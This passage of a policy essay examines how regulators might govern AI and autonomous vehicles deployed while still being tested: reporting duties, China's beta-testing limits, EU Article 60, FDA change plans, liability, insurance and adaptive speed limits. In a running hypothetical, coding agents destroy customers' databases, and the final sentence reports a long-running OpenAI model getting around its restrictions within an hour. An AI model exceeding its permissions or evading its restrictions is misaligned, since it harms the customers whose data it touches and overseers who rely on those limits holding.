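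Waymo has asked the commission to make ride services that use Level 2 systems file the same quarterly reports as autonomous ones. Tesla replied that this would produce "voluminous data of little value" and could discourage companies from using technology that prevents crashes. It added that the commission could request records of particular trips and consult federal crash reports. Waymo would benefit from a heavier burden on a rival, but the quarterly reports would include the miles driven, which are needed along with crash reports to calculate a crash rate.

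### China's limits on testing with customers

China regulates Level 2 systems, which California's permits do not cover. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission* summarises a February 2025 notice from two Chinese regulators on approvals, recalls and online updates for cars with driver assistance. An official guide attached to the notice requires manufacturers to monitor and report safety incidents, and bars names and marketing that suggest a Level 2 system can drive by itself.

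On March 29, a Xiaomi SU7 that had just been in an assisted driving mode crashed at high speed, killing three people. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called carmakers to a meeting in April. The ministry's public statement was fairly general. *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features* (Xiao, 2025) reported that companies had to test their systems rigorously, define the systems' limits clearly and avoid exaggeration.

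Press accounts of the meeting reported further restrictions. ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025) cited reports that carmakers would need approval before testing on customers' cars or sending software updates to those cars. Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash* cited an unnamed source who said officials had told companies not to hold test events with customers before a product was final.

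Requiring approval for every update would make frequent live training almost impossible. Cursor's five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 updates a year, whereas a regulator that took a month to approve each one would allow 12. The requirement could also delay urgent repairs unless the regulator had a faster procedure for them. A carmaker could get around a ban on testing software with customers by declaring the software final and then collecting data from ordinary use.

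It is hard to tell how strictly China enforces these limits, since the strongest ones are known mainly from press reports. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) described Chinese regulation as fragmented and opaque, with no mandatory national safety rule for autonomous vehicles as of April 2026. A draft notice from August 2025 would require driver-assistance systems to respond when a driver falls asleep or lets go of the wheel, for example by slowing down or pulling over, and would forbid companies from turning this monitoring off. Digital Policy Alert's *Notice on strengthening recall, production consistency supervision, and standardised publicity* lists the consultation on the draft as closed in September 2025 but records no final version.

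### Consent and time limits in Europe

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act sets out a general procedure for testing AI on real people outside the laboratory before the system meets all the Act's requirements. It covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The company must submit a plan to a national authority and can go ahead if the authority does not answer within 30 days, unless national law requires explicit approval. A test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six.

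Participants must normally give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time and ask the company to delete their personal data, but withdrawal does not affect work the company has already done, which could include training. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This requirement resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's condition for safe exploration, and it means the test cannot provide data on irreversible actions.

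A company cannot avoid the Act by giving a product away as a free beta, because supplying it commercially counts as putting it on the market whether or not customers pay. It can more easily avoid Article 60, which applies only to systems classified as high-risk. A coding agent that edits a shop's database would usually not be classified as high-risk.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, gives companies less reason to use Article 60 for now. It postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, a company can release a hiring system without meeting those requirements, so it gains little from accepting Article 60's time limit and asking applicants for consent. The European Commission's proposal for the amendment would also have opened Article 60 to AI in products such as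 machinery.

### Medical trials and pre-approved changes

US law separates testing from sale more strictly for medical devices. A company needs an investigational device exemption to study an unapproved device on patients. If the device poses a significant risk, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and an ethics board must both approve the study, and patients normally have to give informed consent. The company cannot promote the device as safe or effective, charge more than is needed to recover its costs, or unduly prolong the study. These limits would prevent a company from selling a product as a "beta" for years while collecting evidence for approval.

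An approved AI device may need another review whenever its maker changes it significantly. Since 2022, US law has let companies ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes. The plan also explains how the company will collect data, retrain the system, and test and release each new version, and it includes a risk assessment. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

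Suppose the FDA approves software that detects bleeding in brain scans, along with a plan that lets the company retrain it on new scans and release a new version only if it misses no more than 5% of the bleeds in a fixed test. The company could then update the software every month, but it would need another review before using it to detect tumours. A developer with a plan like this can learn from use but must meet a standard set before the results are known.

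Some medical software is exempt from device rules because it only advises doctors, who must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations. As with driver assistance, the legal requirements are lighter because a person is responsible, and that person may have little time to check. Doctors can also use an approved device for purposes the FDA has not reviewed, and its maker may learn from that use.

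### When a rule covers only one company

Many AI products combine one company's general-purpose model with another company's adaptations. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a theoretical model to show that a regulator can make the final product less safe by setting a standard only for the adapting company.

The simplest version of the model treats safety as a number. Suppose one company develops an AI system and another adapts it into a product. Each earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product's safety is 1.0 and each company's profit is 0.75. If a regulator requires the adapting company to bring the product up to 0.9, the developer can add nothing, because the adapting company must then supply the full 0.9. The adapting company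 still takes part, since it earns 0.9 and pays 0.81. The developer's profit rises to 0.9, and the product's safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

If the regulator also required the developer to supply at least 0.5, safety would return to 1.0. In a more detailed example with three adapting companies, Laufer and colleagues found that a weak standard applied only to those companies reduced safety in two of the three products. Standards for both the developer and the adapting companies prevented this. The reduction occurs only if the developer would have invested in safety without regulation. In that case, requiring a testing permit only from the company that connects a coding agent to customers' databases could lead the model's developer to test less.

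### Removing the gain from data

Regulators can also order a company to delete models it built from users' data. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos. The FTC had accused the company of misleading people about its use of facial recognition and of keeping photos after users closed their accounts. In 2022, the FTC required the company behind Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, to destroy algorithms it had built with data collected without parents' permission.

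A deletion order can cost a developer more than the unlawful data was worth. Even if only 1% of the training data was collected unlawfully, the developer might have to discard the whole model and train another. The order is harder to enforce if the developer has used that model to train others, or if its engineers remember which failures they found. The order also does not compensate the people whose data the developer used.

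These orders depend on a violation in how the company obtained or used the data. A developer that disclosed its practices and obtained any necessary consent may avoid them, even if its system was untested and harmed someone. A law aimed at the incentive itself could bar developers from training on records from untested conditions. Developers could still use the records to measure failures, but correcting those failures would be harder.

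Opt-outs such as GitHub's leave users exposed to a new version's mistakes, but they reduce the developer's gain from each deployment. The table shows the effect on the highest probability of harm at which the developer would still deploy. It uses the earlier numerical example, in which each unit of deployment is worth 1 to the developer plus 0.5 for the data, and a harmful system causes damage of 5.

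| Rule | Gain from use and data | Share of damage the developer pays | Deploys up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 30% | 100% |
| Half of users opt out | 1.25 | 30% | 83% |
| No training on user data | 1.00 | 30% | 67% |
| Liability for half the damage | 1.50 | 50% | 60% |
| Liability for all the damage | 1.50 | 100% | 30% |
| Full liability and no training on user data | 1.00 | 100% | 20% |

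A planner who ignored the value of data would deploy up to 20%, so even a complete ban on training would leave the developer far too willing to deploy. The figures assume that every user's data is equally valuable. If the half of users who opted out were those with unusual databases, the developer would lose more than half of the data's value.

### Making developers pay for harm

Full liability does more than a training ban in this example, and it lets the developer keep useful data. Whether it would work as well in practice depends on how much the people harmed can recover. Software contracts often limit the seller's liability to roughly what the customer has paid. If a customer pays $240 a year and loses a database that costs $100,000 to rebuild, such a limit would cap the developer's payment at about 0.24% of the damage. An outsider has not agreed to this limit, but US courts often refuse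 to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence, so the renter who loses a booking might recover nothing from the agent's developer.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and covers software, including software that a company supplies commercially for free. Individuals can claim for destroyed data without proving negligence. However, the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, and businesses cannot claim under it, so it would cover few of the losses that coding agents cause on companies' databases. In many cases, a developer can also avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer could not use this defense merely because it had failed to run an available test.

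Mandatory insurance makes it more likely that a company can pay damages, but the required amount has to grow with the risk. The California DMV requires a company testing driverless cars to show that it can pay $5 million. The amount is the same for any number of cars, so this works out to $500,000 per car for a fleet of ten and $5,000 per car for a fleet of 1,000.

In a 2023 version of their paper on beta testing, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough to produce the best outcome for society. When tests were cheap, combining mandatory testing with liability came close to that outcome, even if developers could not pay for all the harm they caused.

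An example with invented numbers shows why the combination can work. A start-up worth $50 million expects to earn $20 million from a new system that has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million. But because the start-up can lose at most $50 million, its own expected loss is only $5 million, and liability alone would not stop the release.

Now suppose that a regulator requires a test that detects 90% of harmful systems and never flags a harmless one. If the system fails the test, the start-up knows that a release would cost it all $50 million, so it withdraws the system. If the system passes, the probability of harm falls to about 1.1% and the expected damage to about $11 million, which is less than the benefit. The start-up needs the test to know that it should stop, but it could ignore a failed test if it were not liable for the damage. The regulator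 still has to make sure that the test is run honestly and covers the conditions in which people will use the system.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed another way to deal with damage too large for a company to pay for. Courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could plausibly have become catastrophes, so a developer would have to take the larger risk into account before it caused a loss that nobody could compensate. Judges would have to estimate how close an accident came to being much worse, which may be difficult with an unfamiliar system.

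### A speed limit that follows the evidence

Permits usually limit where a company may operate, and liability makes it pay for harm. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose controlling how fast a company expands. Under an adaptive speed limit, a regulator sets a maximum scale for each period and changes future limits as it learns more. In the model, information comes from both using the technology and waiting.

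A simple version for the coding agent could use the formula for a clean record. A regulator could limit each stage to the number of tasks that would be expected to destroy ten databases if the failure rate were at its 95% upper bound. After 3,000 clean tasks, that bound is 1 in 1,000, so the regulator permits another 10,000 tasks. If all of those go well, the bound falls to about 1 in 4,300 and the regulator permits about 43,000 more. If the agent starts destroying databases, the regulator does not raise the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo's own limit comes from a fuller calculation that also counts the benefits lost by waiting.

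The company may know more than the regulator, care less about harm than society does, or keep an unusually large share of the gains. According to Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem, an adaptive speed limit gives the best possible worst-case guarantee across all the ways of learning and company preferences their model allows. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in control and had only its own information, then lets the company expand no faster than that.

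The regulator benefits when the company stays below the limit. If a company that is more willing than society to take risks still holds back, it must have learned something worrying or expect to learn something useful by waiting. For example, the coding agent's developer might use only 20,000 of its 43,000 permitted tasks because its logs contain several near misses the regulator has not seen. In that case, society would also want the developer to slow down.

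The limit is useful against the data incentive because the regulator does not need to know how much the company values its data. A company that wanted data above all else would expand exactly as fast as the regulator allowed. The drawback is that a company that knows its system is safe still has to wait until the regulator has enough evidence.

A regulator might threaten a heavy tax on rapid growth and later prefer to drop it, and a company that expected this could ignore the threat. In their second theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology can take only a finite number of scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both has the best guarantee and would never give the regulator a reason to replace it later.

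Both results assume that the company can never reduce its scale. This fits publishing a model's weights, but a company that runs an agent on its own servers can withdraw access. The results do not show that a speed limit is the best policy when withdrawal is possible. The analysis also includes only one company, so it leaves out competition.

The results also require a limit that the company cannot break, which the model represents as an infinite penalty. A real fine has to be large enough to offset the chance that the regulator misses the violation. If a company could earn $20 million by exceeding the limit, with a 10% chance of being caught, the fine would need to be over $200 million. A start-up worth $50 million could not pay that, so the regulator would need direct control, such as a permit for each car.

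Nevada has capped the number of robotaxis companies can run, and it raised Tesla's cap sharply within a month. Popa (2026), in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*, reported that an interim order of July 27 limited Tesla to 10 cars in the Las Vegas Strip corridor, kept its passenger trips off roads with speed limits above 45 mph and barred airport pickups. On August 20, the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) approved up to 5,000 Tesla cars across Clark County for the first 12 months, and up to 1,000 each for Waymo and another company, Aviari.

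Nevada's cap on Tesla robotaxis rose from 10 to 5,000 in 24 days. IT之家's *特斯拉获内华达州批准，可部署最多5000辆Robotaxi* (2026) reported that Tesla expected to start commercial rides within 30 days of the August decision, so the increase did not follow a period of paid service. Even if all ten cars had driven 200 miles a day since the interim order, they would have covered 48,000 miles. Tesla may have given the regulator other evidence, but 快科技's *申请5000辆 结果只批10辆！特斯拉Robotaxi车队在内华达州被带紧箍咒* (2026) noted that the regulator had not publicly explained the original cut to ten.

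The new cap is unlikely to slow Tesla soon. According to 快科技, Tesla had only about 20 unsupervised robotaxis in service at once nationwide, and the company told the regulator it had no immediate plan to deploy all 5,000. The limits on where and how the cars drive may matter more, because the Nevada Transportation Authority must approve any change to them.

### Measuring the scale of an agent

A regulator can count robotaxis, but the scale of a general-purpose agent is much harder to measure. Counting users would treat a person who asks for a summary the same as a company that lets the agent manage its payments. It would also miss growth in use by existing users. At Anthropic, the longest stretches of unattended work by Claude Code nearly doubled in a few months, which would not have shown up in a count of accounts. A company could get around a limit on the number of tasks by combining several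 small tasks into one long one.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* offers a better starting point with its idea of authority exposure, which combines the data a system can reach, the workflows it is part of and the actions it can take for others. In the paper's model, the damage from a security breach is

damage = *λ* × *α* × *a*,

where *α* is how widely an organisation uses AI, *a* is the authority exposure and *λ* reflects how badly the damage can spread. If 1,000 agents that only read support tickets each have an authority score of 1, and 50 agents that can edit live databases each have a score of 40, the smaller group has twice the total exposure. A regulator would have to invent these scores, since there is no standard unit of authority.

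The developer may not know how much authority its agents have. The paper cites a 2026 survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. Customers often set these privileges, so a regulator would need information from them as well. The regulator would also have to decide whether a well-designed limit on permissions should let a developer serve more customers.

A regulator could instead count irreversible actions. Anthropic classed 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled as apparently irreversible. At that rate, a billion actions a month would include eight million irreversible ones. But an unwanted email would count the same as the deletion of a hospital's records.

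Separate limits for each dangerous permission would be easier to enforce. A regulator could leave read-only access unlimited, allow write access to 100 live databases at first, and raise that number as evidence accumulated. A new permission, such as making payments, would start with its own low limit. The count would be reliable only if agents stayed within their permissions, but OpenAI's long-running model found a way around its restrictions in about an hour.
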